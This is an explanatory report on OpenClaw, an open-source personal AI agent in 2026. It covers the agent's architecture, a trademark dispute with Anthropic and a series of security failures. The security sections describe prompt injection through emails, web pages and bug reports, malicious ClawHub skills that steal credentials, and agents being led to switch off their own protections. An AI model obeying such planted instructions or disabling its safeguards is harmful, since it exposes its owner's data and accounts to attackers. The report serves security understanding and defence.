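# How AI developers responded to OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, in 2026

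## What OpenClaw is and what a developer's safety framework covers

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out using the user's own files, accounts and passwords. It runs on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine, and the user talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw has no AI model of its own, so it sends each request to a language model the user has chosen and acts on the answer. Often a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI sells access to that model. When OpenClaw spread in January 2026, these companies' models were being used in software the companies had not written, on machines they did not control and with permissions they had not granted. Several of the companies had published policies for handling dangerous models. Whether such a policy applies to a program like OpenClaw depends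 on how the program works and what the policy is for.

### From weekend project to mass adoption

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, short for "WhatsApp Relay". By early January it was called Clawdbot. After a trademark request from Anthropic, it was renamed twice in the last week of January, the second time to OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

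In the OpenClaw site's post announcing the final name, Steinberger wrote that his weekend project now had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and had drawn two million visitors in one week. Just after that renaming, the programmer Simon Willison put the count at over 114,000 stars and remarked on how many people were adopting a program that was still awkward to set up. By 2 March, the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code that others can modify.

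A star is a one-click bookmark and does not show that anyone installed the program. Sims gives better evidence of use in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, reporting that researchers at the security company Token had found OpenClaw in use at one-fifth of the company's clients, possibly without the knowledge of their IT departments. The sample covers only one firm's customers, and a client might have been counted because of a single employee. Still, the finding indicates that people were using OpenClaw at companies within weeks of its becoming famous.

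### One request, from chat to calendar

Suppose a user opens Telegram and asks the agent to move a dentist appointment to Thursday.

The message goes first to the chat company. Telegram can read messages sent to bots on its service, but WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, delivers them without reading them. The only credential involved at this point is the user's chat login.

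Next the message reaches the gateway, the OpenClaw process that runs continuously on the user's machine. According to the *Gateway architecture* page of OpenClaw's manual, a single gateway holds all the chat connections, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. It therefore also holds the login for each of them. The gateway checks who sent the message. By default, as of May 2026, it sends a stranger a short pairing code and ignores their message until the owner approves the code.

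No outside company sees this step unless the user has rented the server from one. But the machine now holds data worth stealing. In its security guidance, the OpenClaw project says the program's folder may contain chat credentials, keys and login tokens for the model providers, and transcripts of past sessions, including private messages. *OpenClaw Threat Model*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated the storage of these credentials a critical threat because the program keeps them in unencrypted files that anyone with read access to the folder can read.

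The gateway then assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for this run. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply all of this each time. According to OpenClaw's *Context*, it includes the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions, any attachments, and a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions that OpenClaw rebuilds for every run. The system prompt contains a list of available tools, the time, and a fixed set of text files from the user's workspace, with names like USER.md and SOUL.md. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* explains that the agent's longer memory consists of text files on disk, which the user can open and edit. A memory file stays on the machine until something loads it into the context.

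Skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, work in a similar way. The system prompt includes only each skill's name, description and location. To use a calendar-management skill, for example, the model first has to load the full instructions.

The gateway then calls the model, which is when the model developer sees the user's data. The call includes the entire context, along with a key or token that identifies the paying account. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant booking, for which the gateway might pass along the user's free evenings and dietary preferences. For the dentist, it might pass along a week of appointments and an old message about a toothache. Steinberger advertised OpenClaw by promising that the user's data stays on the user's own infrastructure. The program does store data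 there, but every call to a hosted model sends some of it to the company that runs the model. Only a model running on the user's own hardware avoids this.

The user's other passwords are not normally sent to the model, but one can be if the agent opens a file that contains it, because the file's contents are added to the context. The OpenClaw project therefore advises users to keep secrets out of prompts and out of any folder the agent can reach.

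The model cannot move an appointment directly, so it returns structured requests for tool calls. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes how the harness checks each request against the tool's expected format, executes it, and returns the result to the model for the next decision. The first call might fetch the calendar entry, the second might open the clinic's booking page in a browser, and the third might write to the receptionist. The model developer receives the output of each call. To the calendar company and the clinic's booking service, the activity looks like their customer logged in as usual.

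The agent can also reach the most credentials at this step. OpenClaw can run any command the user could type, read and write files, and send messages. If the browser it controls is already logged in to accounts, the model can act in those accounts. As of May 2026, OpenClaw by default ran commands on the machine without asking the user first, which the project describes as intentional and suited to a single trusted owner. The user had to switch on sandboxing, which confines the agent's actions to a sealed-off part of the system. By default, then, even a task that needs only one calendar and one web page runs with access to nearly everything the owner can open.

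When the model has nothing further to request, it writes a reply. The gateway delivers this to Telegram and saves the exchange to disk.

### Prompt injection

The dentist example is vulnerable at the step where the agent reads the clinic's confirmation email, because the email's text enters the same context as the user's request. If someone has planted an instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox to another address, the model may follow it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker only has to write something the agent will later read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The attacker doesn't need to break into the machine or be on the list of people who may message the agent.

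OpenClaw has some defences against prompt injection. It wraps outside text in markers that label it as untrusted, and it removes strings that imitate the formatting a model uses to distinguish its instructions from other text. The project does not claim that these measures are enough. Its security guidance describes instructions in the system prompt as soft guidance only. The hard limits come from tool restrictions, approval prompts, sandboxing and lists of permitted senders, all of which the user can turn off. In his January post, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry. He urged people to use strong models because weaker ones are more vulnerable, which means the defence depends partly on the company that trained the model.

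The project also limits what it accepts as a flaw in its own code. It usually closes reports that demonstrate only prompt injection; the reporter has to show that the attack got past an authentication check, a tool restriction, a sandbox or some other documented barrier. This makes some sense, because no harness maker can fix a model's tendency to follow injected instructions. But where commands run without approval and no sandbox is on, an injected instruction may be able to do damage without getting past any barrier.

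### Who controls what

The user's one message to the dentist's office involves four parties, and each of them controls a different part of what happens.

The model developer trains the model, sets the price of access and can close an account. It also influences how readily the model follows a planted instruction. It sees the context sent with each call, but it has no control over whether the agent runs in a sandbox or in a browser where the user's bank account is open in another tab.

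The harness maker is responsible first for those matters, because it decides which tools exist and what the defaults are. At the end of January 2026, the harness maker was Steinberger and a few maintainers he had added over the previous few days. He wrote that the project had grown too big for him to maintain alone. He had released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, so he could improve the next version but could not recall copies people already had.

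The person who deploys the agent picks the model, grants the permissions and decides who may send it messages. Sims found that some users had given the agent credit card details so it could make purchases. The security guidance assumes that only this person gives the agent orders. If several colleagues can message one agent in a shared Slack channel, each can use all the permissions its owner gave it, including any access to private files.

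OpenClaw also affects people who never installed it or accepted any terms, such as a receptionist who gets the agent's message or a friend whose texts are in the conversation history. Their words may go to the model developer along with the rest of the context. Outsiders can also be attackers. Sims pointed out that other people in a chat room could simply message OpenClaw and ask it to do things on the machine where it runs.

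In a first-party agent, which a model developer builds and operates itself, the same company trains the model and sets the defaults. FitzGerald, who writes about competition, welcomes OpenClaw for showing that separate parties can do these two jobs. Users keep their data and connections when they change models, and no single company can steer every choice towards its own products. But the separation also makes security harder. Anthropic could make Claude harder to fool but could not switch on a sandbox in OpenClaw, while Steinberger, who could, had no way to retrain Claude. The deployer could undo the work of either by loosening the settings or choosing a weaker model.

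### Swapping the model, and paying for it

Users can change OpenClaw's model with a one-line command and keep its memory, skills and chat connections. FitzGerald lists Claude, ChatGPT and the open-source DeepSeek among the options, and the January release of OpenClaw added two more Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Users had taken to calling the program "Claude with hands", a description that freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* rejects as almost entirely wrong. The harness gives the program its ability to act, and it works with other models too. If a developer cuts OpenClaw off, the agent can therefore keep running with the same permissions on another supplier's model, possibly one that is easier to trick.

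Users of hosted models pay in one of two ways, and the difference later became very important to the developers. The first is through an API key, a credential that lets the developer charge the user for each token, or fragment of a word, that the model reads or writes. An agent reads a lot, partly because the harness resends the system prompt and tool definitions with each call. In a sample report in OpenClaw's manual, the system prompt takes up about 9,600 tokens and the tool definitions about 8,000 more. At that size, a task that takes ten calls would involve about 176,000 tokens before counting the conversation, though developers commonly charge less for text that they have recently processed.

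The second way is to log in with a subscription. The user signs in to an ordinary consumer account, and the harness receives an OAuth token that lets it make calls under that account. OpenClaw users could access OpenAI's models, for instance, with either an API key or a ChatGPT login. With a ChatGPT login, usage counts against the monthly plan instead of pay-per-token credits, according to the manual for a different harness from the software company Docker. OpenClaw's *Authentication* recommends an API key as the more predictable choice for a machine that is always on, though the project supports both methods.

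A subscription appeals to users because, within the plan's limits, the agent can check an inbox every morning and work on long tasks overnight without raising the price. But the developer pays for the computing whether a person or a program uses it, and a flat fee that covers a typical person's use may not cover an agent's.

### Safety frameworks and the documents around them

A safety framework is a policy that an AI company writes to bind itself, ideally before it knows how capable its next model will be. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework names a few severe harms that a model could contribute to, such as the making of biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. For each harm, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which existing precautions would no longer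 be enough. The company tests its models against these thresholds, generally before release, and tries hard to draw out the relevant abilities so as not to underestimate them. If a model reaches a threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), filters on what the model will answer, or a limited release. The company may also have to hold the model back until the safeguards are ready.

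Under a safety framework, a developer mainly tests the model. Testers often give it a harness with tools such as a command line and a browser, because a model can do more with them than by only answering questions. OpenClaw raised a somewhat different problem because people connected it to models already on sale, which then acted with real credentials under defaults that a third party had chosen. A hijacked mailbox seriously harms its owner, but that harm is far smaller than the catastrophes for which the companies wrote their thresholds. A framework could still apply if better tools and longer unattended operation carried a model over a threshold it had not reached in testing, or if the company had promised to test again when people began using a released model in new ways.

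Developers publish other documents that people easily confuse with a safety framework. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as commit fraud or write malware, and the developer enforces it by blocking requests or suspending accounts. The terms of service are the contract for the account. They set out who may log in, with what software, and when the company may end the contract. A system card is a report, published with a new model or product, on how the developer tested it and which safeguards it added. It may well include results on prompt injection, but a score from the developer's own test set-up does not necessarily apply to a harness with other tools and looser defaults.

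Actions under a developer's usage policy, terms of service and safety framework can look alike from the outside. A developer that suspends an OpenClaw user for sending spam is applying its usage policy. If it refuses a subscription login because the login comes from software it didn't make, it is relying on its terms of service. An action is a response under the safety framework only if the developer has assessed what the model can do, compared the finding with a threshold, and based its safeguards on the result.

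## Anthropic's trademark request and the two renamings, January 2026

On 27 January 2026, Anthropic emailed Steinberger to ask him to rename his project, then called Clawdbot. Anthropic based the request on trademark law, which protects the names and signs that identify a product's maker. Trademark law is separate from a developer's usage policy, terms of service and safety framework, and it applies whether or not the software is safe.

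### A pun on Claude

In the January post on OpenClaw's site, Steinberger described "Clawd", the name he adopted in November 2025, as a pun on "Claude" with a claw. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already had a mascot called Clawd, a small pixelated creature that Stark Insider (2025) wrote about in October. Business Insider's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent* traces the name Clawdbot to this mascot.

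Steinberger thought the name was legally safe. In a podcast episode released three days before the renaming, he said he had looked it up and found no trademark.

### The email and the hour that followed

The most detailed timeline comes from OpenClaw's page of project lore. According to the page, Anthropic's email arrived at 5am on 27 January and Steinberger chose a new name at 6:14am. The page is a jokey document for fans, and someone appears to have replaced the old names in it with "OpenClaw". As a result, it has Steinberger choosing "openclaw" three days before the project adopted that name, and it also calls the agent by that name when describing an incident from December 2025.

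Steinberger chose the name Moltbot that morning because lobsters molt, or shed their shells, to grow. He confirmed in his January post that the name came out of a 5am discussion with users on Discord, a chat service. Business Today's *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become Moltbot* (2026) reported the email and the new name on 28 January, so the date is reliable, though the exact times may not be. One later summary describes weeks of negotiation, which is hard to reconcile with this timeline or with a podcast in which he was still defending the old name.

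Steinberger's descriptions of the email varied. On X, he wrote that Anthropic had "forced" him to rename the account and that the decision wasn't his. In Business Insider's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*, he praised the company for sending "someone internally" instead of its lawyers. In his post of 30 January, he wrote that Anthropic's "legal team" had asked politely, and added "Fair enough."

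These statements can all be true. The Hans India's *Clawdbot Rebrands as Moltbot After Anthropic Trademark Dispute* quotes the opening of the X post, which is addressed to "Crypto folks". Cryptocurrency traders had been harassing Steinberger over a token that used the Clawd name, so he had reason to stress that the change wasn't his idea. He seems to have spoken to Business Insider on the same day, since he complained about everything that had gone wrong "today". The person who wrote to him could have worked in Anthropic's legal department rather than at an outside law firm. A lone programmer also has little choice when a company that owns a registered trademark asks him to change a name, even if it asks politely.

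Some reporters described the exchange more harshly. Drew, in *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters*, attributed both renamings to "legal threats" from Anthropic. Rudra (2026), in *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?*, wrote that the project had survived the company's trademark lawyers. Steinberger described pressure but also courtesy. His account deserves more weight on the email's tone because he received it, though it gives only one side.

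### Seized accounts and fake tokens

When someone changes a username on X or GitHub, the old one can become available to others. Steinberger had to change names on both sites at once. VibecodedThis, a blog that summarised his later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, says about five seconds passed between his clicking "rename" in one browser tab and doing so in the other. The trademark lawyer Xavier Morales puts the gap at ten seconds in Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces “Clawdbot” to Rebrand as “Moltbot”*. Either gap was long enough for scammers, who use automated programs to watch for newly released names.

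Sources disagree about which X username the scammers took. Morales says it was the old one, while a digest of the second Business Insider article says it was the new Moltbot one. The lore page now gives it as "@openclaw", which doesn't settle the question. The page also says that Steinberger, in his hurry, accidentally renamed his personal GitHub account too, and that bots took his username, "steipete", within minutes. He had to ask contacts at X and a senior executive at GitHub for help.

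According to VibecodedThis, the scammers also distributed malware from Steinberger's GitHub account and hijacked his packages on npm, a service programmers use to install code. Users following an old link could have installed the scammers' program instead of the agent. The number who did is unknown.

Other scammers sold cryptocurrency tokens under the project's name. Anyone can create a token cheaply, promote it until the price rises and then sell to latecomers, a fraud known as pump and dump. BrowserAct's *Why Clawdbot Changed Its Name to Moltbot*, a software vendor's blog post, says that a fake $CLAWD token reached a market value of $16 million. Market value is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, not the amount buyers lost. Scammers also created GitHub profiles for a fictitious head of engineering at the project to promote such tokens. Steinberger publicly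 asked traders to stop contacting him and said he would never issue a coin.

He later told Fridman that he had been "close to crying" and had nearly deleted the project, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### From Moltbot to OpenClaw

The name Moltbot lasted three days. Steinberger said he dropped it because it "never quite rolled off the tongue", and the project does not say in its own accounts that Anthropic asked for the second change. Drew's article treats the two renamings as one dispute, as does Fridman, who says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that Anthropic asked for a change "to OpenClaw".

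This time, Steinberger ran trademark searches, bought web domains, had code ready to move users across, and checked the name with OpenAI in advance. According to VibecodedThis, he compared the secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project. The team began at 4am GMT on 30 January and, according to the lore page, moved the GitHub project, X account, npm packages and documentation within three hours. Padmanabhan (2026) reported the new name the same day in *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time*. The preparation protected the account names, but within minutes scammers had launched an $OPENCLAW token with artwork stolen from the project.

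Clawdbot had about 60,000 GitHub stars when Anthropic made its request, and by early February, according to Fortune, OpenClaw had more than 145,000. Morales argues that the forced renaming lost Steinberger "incalculable brand equity", but this growth suggests otherwise. The disputes may even have brought the project publicity.

### Whether Anthropic owned "Clawd"

The main test in US trademark law is likelihood of confusion, meaning whether buyers would probably think two products came from the same company. Morales explains that the test compares how the names look and sound, what they mean and the impression they give. It also assumes buyers encounter the names separately, so changing the spelling may not help if the names sound alike. He cites a ruling that SEYCOS was too close to SEIKO for watches. "Claude" and "Clawd" sound identical in American English. Fridman had to tell his listeners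 that one has a W and the other a U, and the transcript misspells Anthropic's model as "Claud".

Courts consider the products as well as the names. Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic v. Abnormal AI*, about a different dispute, lists how related the goods are, whether they share an audience, how carefully people buy them, and any evidence of actual confusion. Several of these factors would have favoured Anthropic. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* compared the agent's memory with Claude Code's, which suggests that people saw the two products as similar. It also reported that Best Buy had sold out of Mac minis in San Francisco amid the excitement, and excited buyers may not check who made the software.

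Steinberger's trademark search was too narrow. Gleanmark's *ANTHROPIC, PBC*, a list of the company's US trademarks with filings up to March 2026, shows no registration or application for "Clawd". But it does include "Claude", and a name can infringe a registered trademark just by sounding like it. The directory entry *CLAUDE* dates Anthropic's first application for that word to February 2023 and its registration, for online software, to January 2025. A separate entry, also titled *CLAUDE*, dates Anthropic's registration for downloadable software to 23 December 2025, five weeks before the email.

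Anthropic's rights in its mascot, Clawd, were less settled. In January 2026, the company had at most applied to register the mascot's image, although a digest of the second Business Insider article says that it "owns the Clawd trademark". Anthropic had filed two US applications in December 2025 for a design without words, covering AI software and coding tools. The directory entries *Serial #99551820* and *Serial #99554655* identify the design only by number and give its first use as 20 June 2024. The design is probably the mascot, because Business Insider dates Clawd's creation to the same month.

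The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/002* (2026) published a matching British application on 9 January, before Anthropic emailed Steinberger. A search for the word "Clawd" would have missed it because the design contains no words. Both US applications were still pending when Anthropic sent the email. In April, the US trademark office approved the downloadable-software application for publication, which gives others a chance to object. On the same day, it sent Anthropic a non-final action on the online-software application, meaning the company had to resolve some issue before that application could proceed.

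A company can also have rights in a trademark it has used but not registered, though it has to prove them without the legal presumptions that registration provides. Anthropic therefore had a strong claim based on "Claude" and a less certain one based on the mascot. Fridman and The Hans India both say the complaint was about similarity to "Claude", which suggests that Anthropic relied on the stronger claim.

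Trademark owners object to similar names partly because a name used by many unrelated companies stops identifying any of them. Morales, who earns his living from trademark work, says that owners who let such uses pass can weaken their rights, and that Anthropic had to act once Clawdbot became so popular. "Had to" is too strong. As Morales acknowledges, companies can tolerate some uses or sign a coexistence agreement, a contract that lets both names continue. Licensing the name would have been harder, because under US law, an owner who licenses a trademark is expected to control the quality of the products sold under it, and Anthropic had no such control over Clawdbot.

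### Criticism of the request, and what it covered

Clawdbot helped Anthropic by giving people a reason to pay for Claude, and its name advertised the model. Morales reports that some developers considered the request an overreach because Steinberger used Anthropic's official interface, sold no rival model and claimed no connection with the company. Some were already unhappy with Anthropic, which less than three weeks earlier had blocked third-party tools that imitated Claude Code. Morales says developers wary of depending on one company were turning to alternatives such as OpenAI's open-source coding agent, Codex CLI, but he gives no numbers.

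Steinberger joined OpenAI in February. Fortune (2026) reported on 15 February that he said he wanted to build an agent his mother could use and needed access to the latest models and research. The reasons it reported did not include the trademark dispute.

In Anthropic's defense, the name could have made the company look responsible for software it did not control, even if Steinberger never meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic's *Trademark guidelines* prohibit uses of its trademarks that imply endorsement or affiliation. Fortune's February article mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. If the program had still been called Clawdbot, some readers would probably have blamed Anthropic.

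This argument is persuasive for "Clawdbot" but weaker for "Clawbot". When someone suggested removing the "d", Steinberger replied, "Not allowed to". "Claw" does not sound the same as "Claude", and the word remained in the project's final name.

According to the available reports, Anthropic's request concerned the project's name and the accounts that used it. The project renamed its lobster mascot Molty at the same time. None of these reports mentions Anthropic asking for changes to the code or default permissions, threatening to cut off access to Claude, or raising security or safety in the email. Anthropic could have raised such concerns privately, but there is no evidence that it did.

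Rudra's article of 28 January already mentioned security holes that exposed users. Steinberger told Business Insider that the program was "all vibe-coded", meaning that he had relied on AI to write the code, and that he doubted any company would touch it while some problems remained unsolved. Changing the name to Moltbot did not fix those problems or limit what the agent could do on a user's machine.

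## Security failures in the software and its skill marketplace

Researchers began reporting security holes in the program in January 2026, while Steinberger was still settling on a name for it. Some were bugs in the code, which the maintainers could patch. Patches did much less to stop attackers from getting in through careless settings, skills written by strangers, or the broad permissions that made the agent useful.

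### Gateways open to the internet

The gateway has a control connection in addition to its links to chat apps. According to *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, anyone with access to that connection controls the agent and inherits all its permissions. Thoughtworks restricted the program on its own managed machines.

On a laptop, the control connection should accept only programs running on the same machine. An owner who rents a server usually wants to reach the agent from a phone or another computer, and one quick way is to let the gateway accept connections from any address. If the gateway also requires no password or token, a stranger can send it commands without exploiting a bug.

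Around the time of OpenClaw's first renaming, researchers found hundreds of gateways that, according to rekt.news, which covers cryptocurrency thefts, had no authentication and gave anyone who found them access to a command line.

Later counts of exposed instances were much larger. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, counted more than 28,000 in February. TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* reported that a scan of the public internet found over 30,000. In May, Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reported about 245,000.

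For such a count, a scanner typically sends a connection request to every address in a large range and records which ones reply as OpenClaw typically does. Two careful scans can produce very different totals. A scan on a single day misses servers that are off that day, while a running total over several weeks includes servers whose owners have since closed them. A server that answers at several addresses may be counted more than once. A scanner that looks for the word "OpenClaw" may miss an old copy that still identifies itself as Clawdbot. The program was also spreading, so a count in May should be higher than one in February. Even so, Clawspiral's figure is about eight times the others and comes from a minor site, so it needs confirmation from a better source.

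A reply shows that a gateway is reachable, but an attacker can exploit it only if it lacks authentication, it has an unpatched flaw, or the attacker has a stolen token. TechBullion claims that all of the 30,000 instances it reported ran without authentication, but confirming this requires a further test of each server. The same article also promotes a paid OpenClaw hosting service, which is another reason to treat its claim with caution.

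Clawspiral's headline number, 245,000 servers, has a similar problem. It accompanies four flaws that the security company Cyera disclosed in April and the maintainers have since patched. The worst, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker write files outside OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw can use. This flaw matters only where the owner has turned on OpenShell, so it is unlikely that all 245,000 servers were exploitable this way.

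By February, tens of thousands of gateways were probably visible to strangers. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of them strangers could have entered. The scans also missed some people at risk, because an attacker could go through an owner's web browser to reach a gateway that was hidden from scanners.

### Takeover through the owner's browser

The best-known bug of this kind is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst said it allowed a one-click attack that could steal a user's data and keys.

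The bug was in the browser page that owners use to manage the agent. The page took a gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected automatically, and sent the owner's access token to that address. An attacker who got the owner to click a link containing the attacker's own address would receive the token and could use it to control the real gateway. The flaw's severity score is 8.8 out of 10, which is high but not critical, partly because the owner has to click a link.

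Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw at the end of January. The attack on older copies needed a click from the owner, so TechBullion overstates the danger when it describes them as remote shells that anyone on the internet could access. Restricting the gateway to the owner's machine did not fully prevent the attack, because it went through the browser, which was already on that machine.

The company Oasis Security found a related weakness that didn't require a deliberate click. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a malicious web page could hijack an agent on the user's computer during ordinary browsing, without a browser plugin. Many programs trust connections from the computer they run on. A web page can abuse that trust by making the browser connect to the program, unless the program checks which site the request came from.

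### The open Moltbook database

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in the week of the renamings, and Meta later bought it. Owners could connect their OpenClaw agents to Moltbook, where the agents posted and replied to one another.

On 1 February, the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook had left its database exposed, which let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The security company Wiz found about 1.5 million access tokens for agents and 35,000 email addresses in the same database. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's report.

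The mistake was Moltbook's, and no change to OpenClaw's code would have prevented it. A Moltbook token gave control of an agent's account on the site, but not of its owner's computer. Owners were still indirectly at risk because agents read each other's posts. Someone who took over a popular account could post instructions to thousands of agents at once, many of which could run commands and open private files.

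### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill gives an attacker an easier way in, because the owner installs it willingly. The agent reads the skill's instructions as guidance, and any code in the skill's folder can run with the agent's permissions.

Cisco's AI security researchers tested a third-party skill and showed on 28 January that it sent data out of the system and used prompt injection without the user noticing. Cisco also criticised the skill repository for failing to vet uploads.

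In early February, Koi Security audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the project's marketplace, and judged 341 of them, or about 12%, malicious. Researchers named the campaign behind them ClawHavoc. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that the number of malicious skills passed 800 later in February, roughly 20% of the marketplace. TechBullion gives 824 and the same share.

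The raw counts are more reliable than the 20% figure. If 824 skills made up a fifth of the registry, ClawHub held only about 4,100 at the time, and it was growing quickly. The counts also don't measure how many people installed malicious skills. According to TechBullion, some of the 824 stole credentials, others used the owner's computer to mine cryptocurrency, and a few added the agent to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one attacker.

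Wang and colleagues cite another widely repeated figure, a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerable skill isn't necessarily malicious, since its author may have been honest but careless. Many of these skills also probably came from places other than ClawHub, because 31,000 is more than ten times the number Koi found there.

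### Stolen credentials

ClawHavoc mainly targeted the unencrypted file that held users' API keys. According to Auth0, every skill could read this file, so a skill for checking the weather had access to the key billed for model use and any others stored there.

An attacker could also get credentials without using a skill. rekt.news describes a researcher who extracted a user's private key in five minutes by sending an email containing a prompt injection. An agent is likely to leak data if it takes in text from strangers, has access to private information, and can send that information out. Thoughtworks treats email as the clearest case of this danger because an inbox gives the agent all three.

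The third route was ordinary malware. Infostealers are programs that copy saved passwords and keys from infected computers. In February, the security company Hudson Rock confirmed the first case of one taking an OpenClaw configuration. OpenClaw limited some of its credential files to the owner's user account, which keeps out other people who share the computer. But malware that the owner accidentally launches runs under that same account, so it can read the files.

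Changing the stolen keys would not undo all the damage, because the saved transcripts could hold other secrets. OpenClaw masked secrets in its summaries of what tools had done, but not in the raw transcripts.

The local storage that Steinberger advertised also puts a lot of valuable data in a predictable place on a home computer. Geo.tv's *Is OpenClaw, AI agent formerly known as Clawdbot, safe to use?* (2026) relays a warning that such agents could become "honey pots" for malware, and cites the security company SOCRadar's advice to treat the program as "privileged infrastructure". It also quotes Steinberger's admission that "there is no 'perfectly secure' setup."

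### Repairs, and a flood of reports

The maintainers soon had more security reports than they could easily handle. By mid-February, the project had published 73 security advisories, and AISLE, a company whose AI system looks for bugs in code, claimed credit for finding 15 of them. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's site that people had filed 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, and that the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They published 14 of the 109 reports marked critical.

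He complained that many of the rejected reports treated normal behaviour, such as the agent running commands, as a flaw. He has a point, and other open-source projects were receiving similar reports. However, the maintainers' rules usually exclude reports that involve only prompt injection, so the 535 published advisories are a fair guide to the bugs the project accepts as its own but not to how many ways an owner can be harmed.

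The accepted bugs included authentication errors, sandbox escapes, and cases where a device gained wider permissions by reconnecting. Some security changes were broader. The February release notes, *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.12*, list a change that labels everything from the browser as untrusted by default, and another that limits where the program can copy a skill's files. At the end of March, according to *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, the program began blocking plugin installs when its built-in scan found critically dangerous code or failed to finish, though the owner can override the block.

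ClawHub, the skill marketplace, needed its own defences. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February and listed VirusTotal analysis as the protection for skills. VirusTotal is a Google-owned service that checks files with many antivirus products at once. It recognises known malware well, but it may miss a harmful skill that contains only ordinary English instructions to download something or send a file to a stranger.

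The automated scanning flagged legitimate skills and missed malicious ones. Steinberger wrote that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month, including about 460 appeals over wrongly flagged skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new batch of malicious skills on 25 June, including two infostealers for macOS.

The project also expanded its security documentation. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, acknowledged this effort to Fortune (2026) but doubted that the average user would understand the problems it describes. One of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned on Discord that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't work out how to run a command line.

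Steinberger has argued that some critics test the program unfairly. His main example is *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper for which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and found serious failures. He objects that they gave the agents administrator rights and broad command-line access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as the program's default behavior. Disabling the guardrails does make the results less typical, but OpenClaw ran without a sandbox by default, so that part of the test setup matched an ordinary user's.

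### A design problem that patches can't remove

In a May 2026 paper, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research asked whether OpenClaw's weaknesses came from bugs or from its design. They assessed OpenClaw by analysing its architecture and code. Their two penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) were carried out in 2025 on proprietary products, not on OpenClaw.

The researchers credited the project with adding layers of defence. Owners could restrict who messaged the agent, which devices connected to it and which tools it used, and they could run tools inside containers, which are sealed-off environments. The project had also advertised formal verification of several components, meaning mathematical proof that their code behaves as specified. The researchers could not assess this claim because the repository containing the proofs was no longer available.

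The number of settings in OpenClaw also creates a risk. Rules can apply globally or to a particular agent, session or tool, and a complicated order of priority determines which rule takes effect. An owner may believe that a tool is off when a narrower rule has turned it back on. OpenClaw's automatic audit can catch a setting that is dangerous in itself, but it can't detect when a valid setting isn't what the owner intended.

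They are more concerned that the agent, with its default permissions, could edit OpenClaw's own code and configuration. An instruction hidden in a web page, a file or a photo could in theory lead it to switch off its protections one at a time. If the machine also let the agent run administrator commands without a password, an attacker who hijacked a session could change the users' passwords and keep control. The researchers contrast this with CVE-2026-25253, which a patch could fix. The only remedy for this problem is to restrict the agent's permissions, because an agent that can do whatever its owner can do can also disable its own protections.

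The IBM team's two penetration tests found similar weaknesses in proprietary products that had gone through formal review, which suggests that these failures can't all be blamed on a hobby project growing too fast. The first product was an assistant that fixed bugs in code stored on GitHub. The testers hid instructions in a bug report, where a human reader would not see them, and got the assistant to run commands on the server that hosted it. Its developers had allowed only certain commands, but some of those could launch other commands. The second product, a service for building agents, ran whatever code its users supplied, inside a container with unrestricted access to the internet.

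Shea-Blymyer had made much the same argument about OpenClaw in February. He told Fortune that more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous, and that its developers can't easily solve this by fixing bugs. Thoughtworks reached a similar view of sandboxes, saying that an owner who uses one is only deciding how much they are prepared to lose.

### Version 2.0 and after

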